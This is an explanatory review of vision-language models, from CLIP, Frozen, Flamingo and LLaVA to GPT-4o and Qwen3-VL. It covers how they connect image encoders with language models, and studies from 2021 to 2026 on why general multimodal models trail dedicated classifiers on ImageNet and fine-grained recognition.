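The wording of the sentences affected accuracy. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Writing "A photo of a" before each class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5.

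The best version of CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million training examples. That matched the original ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015 that had trained on all of them. The previous zero-shot result, from 2017, was 11.5%, but that system used a smaller dataset and far less compute. CLIP still trailed the best fine-tuned networks, which had already passed 88%.

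### Sketches, digits and distances

By 2021 researchers had collected several sets of pictures that show ImageNet's classes in unfamiliar forms. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports tests on seven of them, including sketches, artistic renditions, video frames and ImageNetV2. On average, a ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these sets by up to 75%.

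These seven sets contain pictures collected from various sources, not photographs altered by computer, such as the smoothed and shuffled ones on which Burgert and colleagues later found CLIP closest to human performance. The two findings agree, but neither explains why CLIP was less fragile. The cause could be the captions, the size and variety of the training set, or the lack of training on ImageNet.

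One experiment by the OpenAI team bears on the last of these explanations. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image features using ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, about as much as the field had gained in three years, but average accuracy on the seven other sets fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on sketches and 4.7 on artistic renditions, and rose clearly only on ImageNetV2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's procedure for choosing pictures. Most of the gain was evidently specific to that procedure. A forecaster who treated the 9.2 points as three years of general progress in vision would have wrongly expected accuracy on sketches to rise.

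CLIP's results varied widely between tasks. On 16 of 27 datasets, zero-shot CLIP outperformed a linear classifier trained on ResNet-50's features. It was more than 20 points ahead on Stanford Cars and on a food dataset, but more than 10 points behind on flowers and on types of aircraft. These differences probably depend on how often each subject appears in CLIP's training pairs and in ImageNet.

CLIP did poorly at counting objects, classifying satellite pictures and detecting tumours in tissue samples. Its accuracy at judging the distance to the nearest car could be close to chance. It scored 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which is lower than the score of a simple classifier that works directly on the pixels. CLIP's developers searched its 400 million training pictures and found almost none that resembled MNIST's. CLIP could read digitally rendered text well, which was common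 in its training data, but this skill did not carry over to handwritten digits, which look easier to people.

The training task may partly explain why vision-language models struggle with spatial relations. *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, by Trott, discusses a benchmark in which a model chooses between captions such as "a mug on a table" and "a mug under a table". The best of the small vision-language models tested scored 47.8%, where chance is 25% and people score 100%. Only about 0.2% of the training captions contained such prepositions. A batch will also rarely include two captions that differ only in the preposition, so a network can match nearly every picture by its objects alone. A similar argument applies to word order, and CLIP's results improved when it was retrained with word-swapped captions as deliberately difficult wrong answers.

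Across five CLIP models spanning a 44-fold range of compute, average zero-shot error on 36 datasets fell smoothly as compute increased, while results on individual datasets were much more erratic. The OpenAI team estimated that zero-shot CLIP would need about 1,000 times more compute to match the best specialised systems overall. Forecasters can extend a trend like this to predict average performance, but it is much less reliable for any single task.

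CLIP also made poor use of examples. When the team replaced the class names with a linear classifier trained on one labelled picture per class, average accuracy fell, and it returned to the zero-shot level only with four pictures per class. By contrast, five volunteers asked to identify 37 breeds of cat and dog averaged 54% with no examples and 76% after seeing one picture of each breed. Zero-shot CLIP scored 93.5% on the same task. CLIP could only rank texts it was given, so it could not write a caption or answer a question.

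### Frozen: pictures as part of a prompt

Large language models could already write and pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) describes Frozen, a DeepMind system that gave such a model access to pictures without changing any of its weights. Frozen combines a transformer of 7 billion weights, trained only on text, with a convolutional vision encoder. The encoder turns each picture into two lists of 4,096 numbers, the same length as the lists the language model uses to represent words. The language model then processes these two "visual tokens" as if they were the first words of a text.

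Training used about 3 million captioned pictures and changed only the encoder's weights. At each step, the language model predicted the caption, and the training algorithm worked backwards through the language model to calculate how each number from the encoder affected the loss. It then adjusted the encoder's weights to reduce that loss. In effect, the encoder learned to produce inputs that made the fixed language model write the right caption.

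Frozen had trained only on captions, but it could answer some questions about pictures. The researchers tested it on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, with and without worked examples in the prompt, and compared several variants:

| Variant | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5% | 38.2% |
| Language model's weights also trained | 24.0% | 29.2% |
| Pictures blacked out in training | 26.2% | 33.3% |
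| Everything trained from scratch | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The pictures added only 3 to 5 points, because the version with blacked-out pictures could guess many answers from the questions. All the versions were far below Oscar, a specialised system trained on VQAv2, which scored 73.8%. Still, the gain from four examples shows that the ability to learn a task from a prompt, which Frozen acquired from text, also worked when the examples contained pictures. But when the researchers gave two kinds of object invented names such as "dax" and "blicket", Frozen applied the names correctly at most 58.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With five invented names it did no better than chance.

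The language model also contributed facts. Shown an aeroplane and asked who invented it, Frozen could answer that the Wright brothers did. The captions could not have taught it this, because the dataset's makers had replaced people's names with general words such as "person". On OK-VQA, a benchmark that requires outside knowledge, Frozen scored 12.6% with four examples. A version using a language model with 400 million weights, trained on the same text, scored 6.6%. Both scores are low, but the difference is evidence of transfer from text to a visual task, because the two systems differed in the language model.

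### Flamingo: cross-attention and web pages

Two tokens can't carry much detail. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) connected a much stronger vision encoder to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. The encoder had already learned to match pictures with text using CLIP's loss. The researchers froze both networks and trained only the parts between them.

The first new part, the resampler, is a small transformer that condenses the encoder's output for a picture or video to 64 tokens, whatever the input's size. These tokens do not join the text sequence. They enter through new cross-attention layers, which the researchers placed before some of the language model's own layers (one in every seven in the largest Flamingo). In self-attention, each word draws on the other words. In cross-attention, each word draws on the picture's tokens instead. If *x* is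 the list of numbers for a word and *v* stands for the picture's tokens, the layer computes

$$x' = x + \tanh(\alpha)\cdot \text{CrossAttention}(x, v)$$

(A similar step with an ordinary small network follows.) The learned number α starts at zero, and tanh(0) = 0, so at first the pictures have no effect on the language model's output. Training then adjusts α to let in as much visual information as helps. Without this gate, training was less stable and the results were worse.

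Flamingo's training data came from the web, with no labels made for machine learning. It included 1.8 billion pictures with short descriptions, 312 million with longer ones, 27 million short videos with text, and about 43 million web pages in which pictures and text alternate. The web pages resemble a prompt with several worked examples, and they turned out to matter most. In tests on a version with about 3 billion weights, removing them cut the overall score from 70.7 to 53.4. (The overall score expresses each result as a percentage of the best published one and averages over five benchmarks.)

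Flamingo scored 56.3% on VQAv2 with no pictured examples in the prompt, 63.1% with four and 67.6% with 32. The best earlier result of this kind was Frozen's 38.2%. A specialised system trained on 444,000 VQAv2 examples reached 80.2%. Flamingo beat the best fine-tuned systems on 6 of 16 benchmarks with at most 32 examples per task and no change to its weights. Fine-tuning still helped a great deal when there was data for it, raising Flamingo's VQAv2 score to 82.0%, but it again produced a network adapted to one task.

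Alayrac and colleagues acknowledged that Flamingo was worse than CLIP-style models at classification. CLIP was trained to choose the best text for a picture, which includes classification as a special case, while Flamingo's training covered a wider range of tasks. They also noted that what the language model had learned about text, though useful in general, may have led it to describe things that weren't in the picture.

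### LLaVA and the projector

In 2023 a university and industry team showed that the connection could be far simpler. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA from two networks that anyone could download: CLIP's image encoder and Vicuna, a language model tuned for conversation. Between them is a projector, which in the first version is a single matrix *W*:

$$H = W \cdot Z$$

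*Z* holds the encoder's output, one list of 1,024 numbers for each patch, and *H* holds the corresponding visual tokens. If the language model represents each word as a list of 4,096 numbers, *W* has 1,024 × 4,096, or about 4.2 million, weights. That is less than a thousandth of the number in a language model with 7 billion weights. The visual tokens go into the same sequence as the words of the question, as in Frozen, so LLaVA needs no cross-attention layers.

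Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. First, they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, on 595,000 captioned pictures. Then they trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples, each pairing an instruction about a picture with a good answer. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so it kept CLIP's weights and still missed any details of a picture that CLIP missed.

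A version of GPT-4 that accepted only text wrote the 158,000 examples. For each photograph, Liu and colleagues gave it captions and the coordinates of labelled boxes from COCO. For one photograph of people loading luggage into a car in an underground car park, GPT-4 received five captions and a list of boxes for people, backpacks and suitcases. It wrote a conversation, a detailed description, and a question about the challenges the people face, with an answer about fitting everything in. A text model thus produced training data for a visual one, but the information about each picture came from the people who had captioned and labelled COCO.

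LLaVA could hold a conversation about a photograph, and on a synthetic test its answers earned 85.1% of GPT-4's score. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes it as a minimal template for later systems and credits most of its behaviour to the instruction data rather than the architecture. The projector's small size is consistent with that, though most of what LLaVA used came from earlier training, on CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs and the language model's text. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) links such systems' tendency to make things up to a shortage of good instruction data, which can leave pictures and words poorly aligned.

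According to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024), the next version, LLaVA-1.5, replaced the single matrix with a small multi-layer network and used a CLIP encoder for larger pictures. This encoder split a picture 336 pixels wide into 14-pixel patches, 24 per side, which gave 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. The original encoder took 224-pixel pictures and gave 16 × 16 = 256. More tokens preserve more detail but take up more of the language model's input. The next model, LLaVA-NeXT, also cut large pictures into pieces and encoded each one separately, along with the whole picture. With four pieces, one picture takes 5 × 576 = 2,880 tokens.

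The three systems divided the learning differently:

| System | Vision encoder | Connection | Language model | Data for connecting them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Trained from scratch | Two visual tokens | Frozen, 7 billion weights | 3 million captions |
| Flamingo | Frozen | Resampler and cross-attention, trained | Frozen, 70 billion weights | About 2.1 billion captioned pictures, plus videos and web pages |
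| LLaVA | Frozen (CLIP) | Projector, trained | Frozen, then trained | 595,000 captions and 158,000 instructions |

LLaVA was trained on 753,000 examples, fewer than ImageNet's 1.28 million, yet it could attempt any task that a user could put into words. It needed so few because both of its main parts were already pretrained.

### Training on both media from the start

Developers can also train one network on text and pictures together from the beginning, instead of joining two finished networks. They can turn pictures into tokens and mix them with words in a single sequence, so that every weight adapts to both. Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023 and described them as multimodal from the start. Joint training avoids relying on a frozen encoder, which limits the visual information that reaches the language model. If an encoder trained to match pictures with captions discards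 the difference between "on" and "under", for example, a projector cannot restore it. But joint training costs more, because the developer has to pay for the whole training run and can't reuse a finished language model.

Early experiments seemed to favour joining finished networks. A version of Frozen trained entirely from scratch scored zero on VQAv2. In the small Flamingo, starting the language model from random weights lowered the overall score from 70.7 to 57.8. Continuing to train the pretrained weights gave 62.7, because the model gradually lost what it had learned from text. LLaVA's second stage did train the language model, but briefly and on text in the style of a chat assistant, which may be why it worked.

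These results are weak evidence against joint training as large developers practise it. The from-scratch version of Frozen learned only from 3 million short captions, which contain few questions and answers. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues concluded that handling new tasks depends on very large amounts of text in which similar tasks occur naturally, and a jointly trained model can have that text too. Alayrac and colleagues made a closer comparison, between freezing the language model and mixing its original text back into the training. They judged that freezing worked better, but this judgement applied only to their own design.

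Joint training also makes transfer harder to measure. Frozen's knowledge of the Wright brothers must have come from text, because its language model was fully trained before it was given any images. When a model trains on images and text together, the knowledge behind a good answer about a photograph could have come from either.

### GPT-4V and the task in the prompt

OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 with examples of it answering questions about pictures, and released this ability to ChatGPT users that September as GPT-4V. The company did not disclose the architecture or training data, so outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4V used a projector, cross-attention or joint training. LLaVA's developers tested their own system on OpenAI's published examples. Like GPT-4, LLaVA gave a sensible answer when asked what was unusual about one of them, a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the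 back of a vehicle.

In the 2010s, a vision network's task was built into its design, so identifying flowers required a separate network. Liu and colleagues made the same point about the vision models before theirs, including those that had learned from captions. With GPT-4V, the user uploaded a photograph and typed what to do. The same weights could name the flower, count the petals, read the label on the pot or explain why the leaves were turning yellow, and users could ask for tasks that no developer had listed.

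Despite that flexibility, GPT-4V was not the best tool for every task: *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) found that it scored well below CLIP on ImageNet. The flexibility also changed how progress had to be tracked. A flower classifier's developers knew which benchmark to run because they had built the classifier for it. For models that take their task from text, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* had already warned in 2021 that many capabilities become clear "only after testing for them".

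## Image classification: general-purpose models against dedicated classifiers, 2023 to 2026

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 was far worse than CLIP at naming the object in a photograph, even though it contains CLIP's image encoder and has at least 20 times as many weights as that encoder. When they asked the 7-billion-weight version what type of object a photograph showed, its answer contained the right ImageNet label 22.8% of the time. CLIP, choosing from the 1,000 class names, was right 74.8% of the time.

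That comparison favours CLIP, because only CLIP had the list of names. The list was too long for LLaVA's input, but GPT-4 Turbo could take it. Zhang and colleagues also used three datasets with shorter lists: 102 kinds of flower, 196 models of car and the 101 broad categories of Caltech-101. With the class names in the prompt, the results were:

| Model | ImageNet | Flowers | Cars | Caltech-101 |
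|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion weights) | list too long | 10.2% | 0.0% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.6% | 79.9% | 58.2% | 94.2% |
| CLIP | 74.8% | 76.0% | 77.5% | 95.8% |
| EVA-CLIP (a larger network of the same kind) | 79.2% | 81.0% | 90.2% | 97.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo was slightly better than CLIP on flowers, but 14 points behind on ImageNet and 19 behind on cars. LLaVA probably scored zero on cars partly because answers had to give the full class name, including make, model and year, so "a red Audi" would be marked wrong.

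### Prompts, inference, training and data

Changing the prompt made little difference. Rewording the question changed LLaVA's ImageNet score by at most about 3 points, and asking GPT-4 Turbo to think step by step raised its score from 60.6% to 62.2%. Accepting synonyms for the class names added 2 or 3 points.

Shortening the list of names helped more. With 100 names to choose from, LLaVA scored 46.6% and CLIP 92.7%. With only two, they scored 94.3% and 99.8%. The gap in points shrank because both models were close to 100%, but LLaVA went from making about seven times as many errors as CLIP to making more than 20 times as many.

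Zhang and colleagues then stopped LLaVA from answering off the list. Instead of letting it write freely, they computed the probability it gave to each class name and took the highest, which raised its ImageNet accuracy from 22.8% to 35.3%. Some names are probable whatever the picture shows, simply because they are common words. A further correction allows for this by scoring each name as

$$t \cdot p(\text{name} \mid \text{picture, question}) + (1 - t) \cdot p(\text{name} \mid \text{question})$$

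When *t* is above 1, the second term is negative, so a name scores lower for being likely without the picture. This brought LLaVA to 47.6%, still 27 points below CLIP. The method requires a separate calculation for each of the 1,000 names.

Another possibility was that the class information disappeared on its way through the language model. To check, the researchers trained a linear probe on the output of LLaVA's last layer, and it reached 77.1%. The same kind of classifier on CLIP's own features reached 85.2%. Most of the information had therefore survived, but LLaVA could not put it into words. (A probe learns from ImageNet's labelled training pictures, so its score measures what is recoverable, not what the model uses.)

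Zhang and colleagues also tested whether predicting text is a poor way to learn classification. They fine-tuned only LLaVA's projector on ImageNet, with each label written out as the answer to a question. This took about 130 GPU-hours and raised accuracy from 22.8% to 85.7%, level with the classifier on CLIP's features. A forecaster who took the earlier score as the limit of LLaVA's design would have underestimated it by more than 60 points.

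The remaining possible explanation was the training data. The researchers counted how often each ImageNet class name appeared in LLaVA's image-text training data. LLaVA was right 82.7% of the time for names that appeared more than 10,000 times, and 3.0% of the time for names that appeared fewer than ten times. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76. CLIP's accuracy on the same classes did not rise with these counts, so the rare classes were not simply harder to recognise. After LLaVA was trained on ImageNet, where every class has a similar number of pictures, its accuracy no longer correlated with the counts either.

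The scoring may have produced some of this correlation, because rare names are often specific and a model that answers "snake" for a particular species gets no credit. Much of LLaVA's gain from fine-tuning may also be specific to ImageNet, as CLIP's was. Still, the data explanation fits more of the results than any other.

LLaVA could also learn to classify flowers from captions instead of plain labels. Fine-tuning it on captions written by GPT-4 that mentioned each flower's name raised its accuracy from 5.9% to 92.0%, compared with 97.6% after fine-tuning on plain labels.

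Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better recognition helps a model answer questions beyond classification. They built ImageWikiQA, a set of 2,000 four-choice questions such as which region the animal in the picture comes from. The original LLaVA scored 38.0%. After training on ImageNet's labels mixed with its usual instruction data, it classified 84.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly and scored 49.8% on ImageWikiQA. The original model scored 55.9% when told what the object was, so the extra training achieved about two-thirds of the gain possible from perfect recognition. Training on ImageNet alone lowered the score to 30.6%, because the model lost some of its ability to answer questions. All the questions concern ImageNet classes, so the result does not show that recognition improved for other objects.

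### Three ways to ask for a label

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, argue that much of the reported weakness comes from the tests. They compared GPT-4o and four models with downloadable weights against dedicated classifiers, using three kinds of test:

- *Closed-world.* The prompt lists all 1,000 class names and the model has to pick one.
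- *Open-world.* The model gets no list and describes the main object as specifically as it can. A text encoder then finds the class name closest in meaning to the answer.
- *Multiple-choice.* The prompt gives four names, one of them correct.

Multiple-choice tests are the most common and the easiest. On one sample of 625 pictures, GPT-4o's accuracy by the original labels ranged over 25 points, depending only on the options:

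| Options in the prompt | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The right name and three random ones | 99.6% |
| The right name and three with similar meanings | 95.9% |
| The right name and three that a strong classifier often confuses with it | 90.7% |
| All 1,000 names | 74.7% |

In the closed-world test, models sometimes gave a name that was not on the list. GPT-4o did this for 5.3% of pictures, Qwen3-VL for 10.5% and LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8%. Earlier studies had counted all such answers as wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead matched each one to the nearest name on the list, as in the open-world test. The match was correct for about a third of GPT-4o's off-list answers and 44% of LLaVA-OneVision's. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 1 point, to 76.4%, and LLaVA-OneVision's by 9 points, to 52.7%.

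LLaVA-OneVision did better still with no list, at 62.0%, and Qwen3-VL also did best in the open-world test. Zhang and colleagues had generally found that models did better with a list, but they looked for the exact class name in the answer, so a model could lose marks for using different words. A weakness of the new method is that its results depend on the text encoder. Qwen3-VL's open-world accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 68.7% across the encoders and settings that Kisel and colleagues tried. For each model they kept the encoder and the test that gave the highest accuracy, so their main figures slightly overstate how well general-purpose models do.

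How researchers group the pictures in each request also affects accuracy. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6% to 27.2% when each request contained ten pictures instead of one. GPT-4o performed well with ten, but its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% when all ten came from the same class, because it tended to give every picture in a request the same label. Sending ImageNet's pictures in class order will therefore inflate the score.

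### Corrected labels for 625 classes

Kisel and colleagues also asked trained annotators to relabel the 31,250 validation pictures of 625 ImageNet classes. The annotators marked every ImageNet class they could find in each picture, with the top 20 predictions of existing models as a reminder of the options. They found one class in 57.8% of the pictures, several in 37.9% and none in 4.3%. In 9.5% of the pictures, they rejected the original label and marked at least one other class.

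A prediction now counts as right if it matches any of a picture's correct labels. If no class applies to a picture, any prediction counts as right. Some pairs of classes, such as "notebook computer" and "laptop", are interchangeable under both the old and the new labels. The last column below covers the 1,894 pictures whose single correct label differs from the original.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Pictures whose one correct label is new |
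|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 70.6% | 36.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.3% | 72.6% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 76.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38.3% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version (CLIP-style, zero-shot) | 84.1% | 87.1% | 33.9% |
| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet's labels) | 90.1% | 90.0% | 26.8% |

EVA-02's overall lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 13.7 points to 7.7. EVA-02 leads by about 10 points on the 86% of pictures whose original label the annotators accepted, but GPT-4o leads by about the same margin on the 9.5% whose label they replaced. InternVL3.5 scores highest of all on the relabelled pictures, though it is well behind GPT-4o overall.

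EVA-02 seems to have learned some of ImageNet's mistakes. It repeated the old label on 61% of the pictures where the annotators had replaced it (5.8% of all the pictures), compared with 38% for GPT-4o (3.6% of all the pictures). ImageNet's training and test pictures were labelled by the same process, so a network can learn an error in training, such as a wrong name for a certain kind of object, and be marked correct for repeating it on the test.

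The corrected labels are least reliable on these pictures. In a second round, annotators reviewed the pictures again alongside four anonymous suggestions: the original label, the first correction, and the predictions of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2. Where GPT-4o's prediction had differed from a single corrected label, they judged that label completely wrong about half the time. GPT-4o's accuracy on pictures with one new label rose from 34% to 55%, though some annotators may have leaned towards its answer because it was among the suggestions. The table uses the first-round labels, so it may understate how well general-purpose models do on mislabelled pictures.

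### How much of the deficit is real

Labelling errors don't fully explain why GPT-4o trails EVA-02. On single-label pictures where annotators confirmed the original label, GPT-4o scores 86.1% and EVA-02 scores 96.4%. EVA-02 had trained on ImageNet, so the zero-shot SigLIP 2 is a fairer comparison. SigLIP 2's lead over GPT-4o falls from 7.7 points to 4.8 with the corrected labels.

The most direct check, and the one Zhang and colleagues began with, compares a multimodal model with its own encoder. Qwen3-VL's developers started from a medium-sized version of SigLIP 2. That encoder scores 86.8% on the corrected labels, about 10 points more than Qwen3-VL, compared with a gap of 14.6 points on the original labels. For LLaVA-OneVision and its encoder, an earlier SigLIP, the gap shrinks from 20.4 points to 15.9. Better labels and better matching of answers therefore remove a substantial part of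 the deficit, but these models still fail to report much of what their encoders can distinguish.

*Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) provides further evidence that the remaining gap is real and that training can reduce it. The study tested 15 models on five-way multiple-choice questions about ImageNet pictures, flowers, pets and food. Multiple choice avoids most of the errors that arise when a model words its answer differently from the label. The questions were still hard, because the four wrong options were those that a separate CLIP-style model rated closest to the picture. Molmo, which does well on general questions about images, scored 68.4%, while its CLIP encoder scored 86.7%. Qwen2-VL scored 87.9%, only 4.6 points below its encoder.

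To find out why, Ghosh and colleagues started from a LLaVA-style model that scored 52.8% and changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Score on the four datasets | Score on general visual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, no caption training | 52.8% | 39.3% |
| Train the projector on captions first | 57.9% | 41.2% |
| Stronger language model | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| Stronger vision encoder | 68.0% | 49.5% |
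| Train the language model on the captions too | 73.4% | 49.9% |

The last two changes improved recognition by about 5 points each but barely affected general visual questions, so a developer who tracked only the general score would have seen little reason to make them. This model still scored 12 points below Qwen2-VL when both were trained on the same instruction data. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the amount of earlier training, which used 1.4 trillion tokens for Qwen2-VL and at most about 400 million for their own models. They lacked the resources to test this, and the two designs also differ in other ways.

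The results suggest that training data explains most of the gap that remains after the labels are corrected. The two explanations also interact, because adding ImageNet's training set to a model's training data should raise its score both by teaching it real distinctions and by teaching it the errors that EVA-02 repeats. Testing such a model on corrected labels would separate the two effects, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Kisel and colleagues did this.

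### Species, breeds and aircraft types

The relabelling left out most wild animals, because people without expert knowledge cannot tell many of them apart. But Kisel and colleagues used an expert's labels for 159 pictures from four classes in the weasel family. The original label was right for only 70% of them. When the models were scored against the expert's labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 84.3%, EVA-02's from 73.6% to 80.5%, and the largest SigLIP 2 model's from 67.9% to 91.8%.

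GPT-4o leads EVA-02 by six pictures here, and the two models fail on different animals. GPT-4o identified all the domestic ferrets but only 18% of the polecats, while EVA-02 identified 60% of the ferrets and 82% of the polecats. Polecats, the ferret's wild ancestors, look much like ferrets. The researchers had renamed the ferret class, which ImageNet called "black-footed ferret", an endangered species that hardly appears in the pictures. Correcting the name helps a model that works from class names, but not one that learned the class from photographs.

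On larger sets, accuracy falls steeply as the categories get narrower. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested InternVL3 on photographs of birds. The model was 99.8% accurate at telling birds from other classes of animal, such as insects. On multiple-choice questions, its accuracy was 90.8% at distinguishing genera, such as albatrosses and gulls, and 61.2% at distinguishing species of the same genus. On yes-or-no questions about species, it scored 62.5%, where guessing gives 50%.

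Networks built for a single domain still did better after both kinds of model had trained on the dataset:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned multimodal model | Best specialised network |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 85.6% | 93.1% |
| Dogs | 86.5% | 97.3% |
| Cars | 90.6% | 97.1% |
| Food | 95.3% | 98.6% |
| Aircraft | 66.2% | 95.4% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current multimodal models trail specialist models. But the scores for birds, dogs, cars and food come from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model with a CLIP encoder, so the table provides little evidence of how a 2026 model would perform after the same training.

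Yu and colleagues' tests on aerial and satellite pictures of aircraft fit the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found inside LLaVA. A linear probe on Qwen3-VL's visual features identified the right aircraft type out of 27 in 96.0% of cases, but Qwen3-VL itself scored only 71.3% on multiple-choice questions, which should be easier. The features distinguished the types, but the model had not learned which name belonged to which type. Fine-tuning on such pictures largely fixed this. As with ImageWikiQA, the new examples had to be mixed with general ones to preserve the model's other abilities. When Yu and colleagues trained a model on fine-grained labels after its general training, its score on a test of diagrams fell from 65.3% to 48.7%, compared with 65.0% when they mixed the two kinds of data.

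Specialists are also much less accurate on species than on broader groups. BioCLIP-2, a CLIP-style network trained on pictures of living things, was the best image encoder in *RealBirdID* (2026). It chose the right genus of bird out of 248 in 76% of cases, and the right species out of 3,561 in 41%. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) compared 18 general-purpose models with two specialists, and all 20 became less accurate at every step from phylum to species. They were also far more accurate when choosing a common name from a list than when supplying it themselves.

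*Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) found that small multimodal models sometimes answer an open question confidently with the name of a species that does not exist. Having the model choose from a closed list of species prevents this error.

As of December 2026, no general-purpose model released that year seems to have a published ImageNet score. Kisel and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, because technical problems prevented a reliable test of GPT-5. *MarrBench* (2026) tests recent models, including Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, but mainly on tasks such as outlining objects and separating the parts of a page.

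In slightly more recent work on fine-grained recognition, Yu and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both become less accurate as the categories narrow. They also compare Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3.5 Flash on the features that birdwatchers use to tell species apart. Accuracy rose from 47% to 61% on colours, from 56% to 65% on patterns and from 72% to 86% on bill length, but fell from 49% to 47% on shapes and from 32% to 23% on tail shape.

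## What text teaches a model about images, and what images teach it about text

The multimodal models in these classification tests had trained on both text and captioned pictures, so their scores do not show how much each contributed. Since 2021, researchers have also compared models that differ only in their training text or only in their training pictures.

### GPT-2's frozen layers on small pictures

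Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, gave pictures to GPT-2 without a vision encoder. They cut each 32 by 32 picture into 64 patches, and a new input layer turned each patch into a list of 768 numbers, the length GPT-2 uses for a word. A new output layer produced the class scores. They trained only these two layers, the position embeddings and the layer normalisation parameters, together 0.086% of the network's 124 million weights. The self-attention layers stayed as they were after training on text, so the network could only combine information from different patches in ways it had learned from text.

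This network reached 68.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, compared with 61.7% for the same network with random frozen weights. A 36-layer version of GPT-2 scored 72.1%, slightly more than the 70.3% of a transformer trained entirely on the pictures, but that transformer had only three layers because deeper ones were unstable in training. Lu and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 had learned from text a kind of computation that works in any medium.

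A reply appeared four months later. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, traced the result to the learning rate, which sets how far training nudges each weight at every step. Lu and colleagues had used a rate of 0.001 for nearly every task. That happens to be just below the point where a fully trained network's accuracy collapses. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, chose the best one for each version of the network, and repeated each run three times:

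| Version of the 12-layer GPT-2 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 in grey, one pixel per token |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, trained on text | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| All weights trained, random start | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| All weights trained, text start | 77.7% | 67.8% |

With suitable learning rates, the frozen text-trained network is 11 points behind full training on CIFAR-10, so text-trained layers do not replace training on pictures. Among frozen networks, though, the text-trained one did better on all four tasks in the reply. When all the weights were trained, starting from the text-trained weights added nearly 6 points on the version of CIFAR-10 where each picture is a sequence of 1,024 grey pixels, but nothing on the ordinary version. Text may have taught GPT-2 to relate distant elements of a long sequence, but that can't be the whole explanation, because starting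 from text did not help with ListOps, a task with long sequences of arithmetic symbols.

### Do text models and image models arrange the world alike?

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. As Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, it holds that larger models trained on more varied data come to represent the world in similar ways, whether they learn from text or from pictures. Text and pictures are both partial records of the same world, so a model that learns enough from either should recover the same structure.

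Testing this requires a way to compare two networks whose internal numbers have nothing in common. Han and colleagues use a measure from Huh and colleagues that compares neighbours. Take *n* pictures with captions. The image model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the text model does the same with each caption. For picture *i*, find the *k* other pictures most similar to it, and call this set $V_i$. For its caption, find the *k* most similar captions, and call this set $L_i$. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

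$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|V_i \cap L_i|}{k}$$

Suppose there are five picture-caption pairs and *k* is 2. For simplicity, each list of numbers is an arrow of length 1 on a flat page, so two items are similar if their arrows point in nearly the same direction. The duck was photographed on open water, so its picture is close to those of the ship and the ferry, but its caption is closer to the other animals' captions.

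| Item | Picture's angle | Nearest pictures | Caption's angle | Nearest captions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0° | tiger, duck | 0° | tiger, duck | 2 of 2 |
| Tiger | 20° | cat, duck | 20° | duck, cat | 2 of 2 |
| Duck | 65° | ship, ferry | 35° | tiger, cat | 0 of 2 |
| Ship | 90° | ferry, duck | 90° | ferry, duck | 2 of 2 |
| Ferry | 100° | ship, duck | 100° | ship, duck | 2 of 2 |

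The score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.8. Neighbours picked at random would give 0.5 here, because each item has only four possible neighbours. With 1,000 pairs and *k* = 20, the setting Han and colleagues use, they would give about 0.02.

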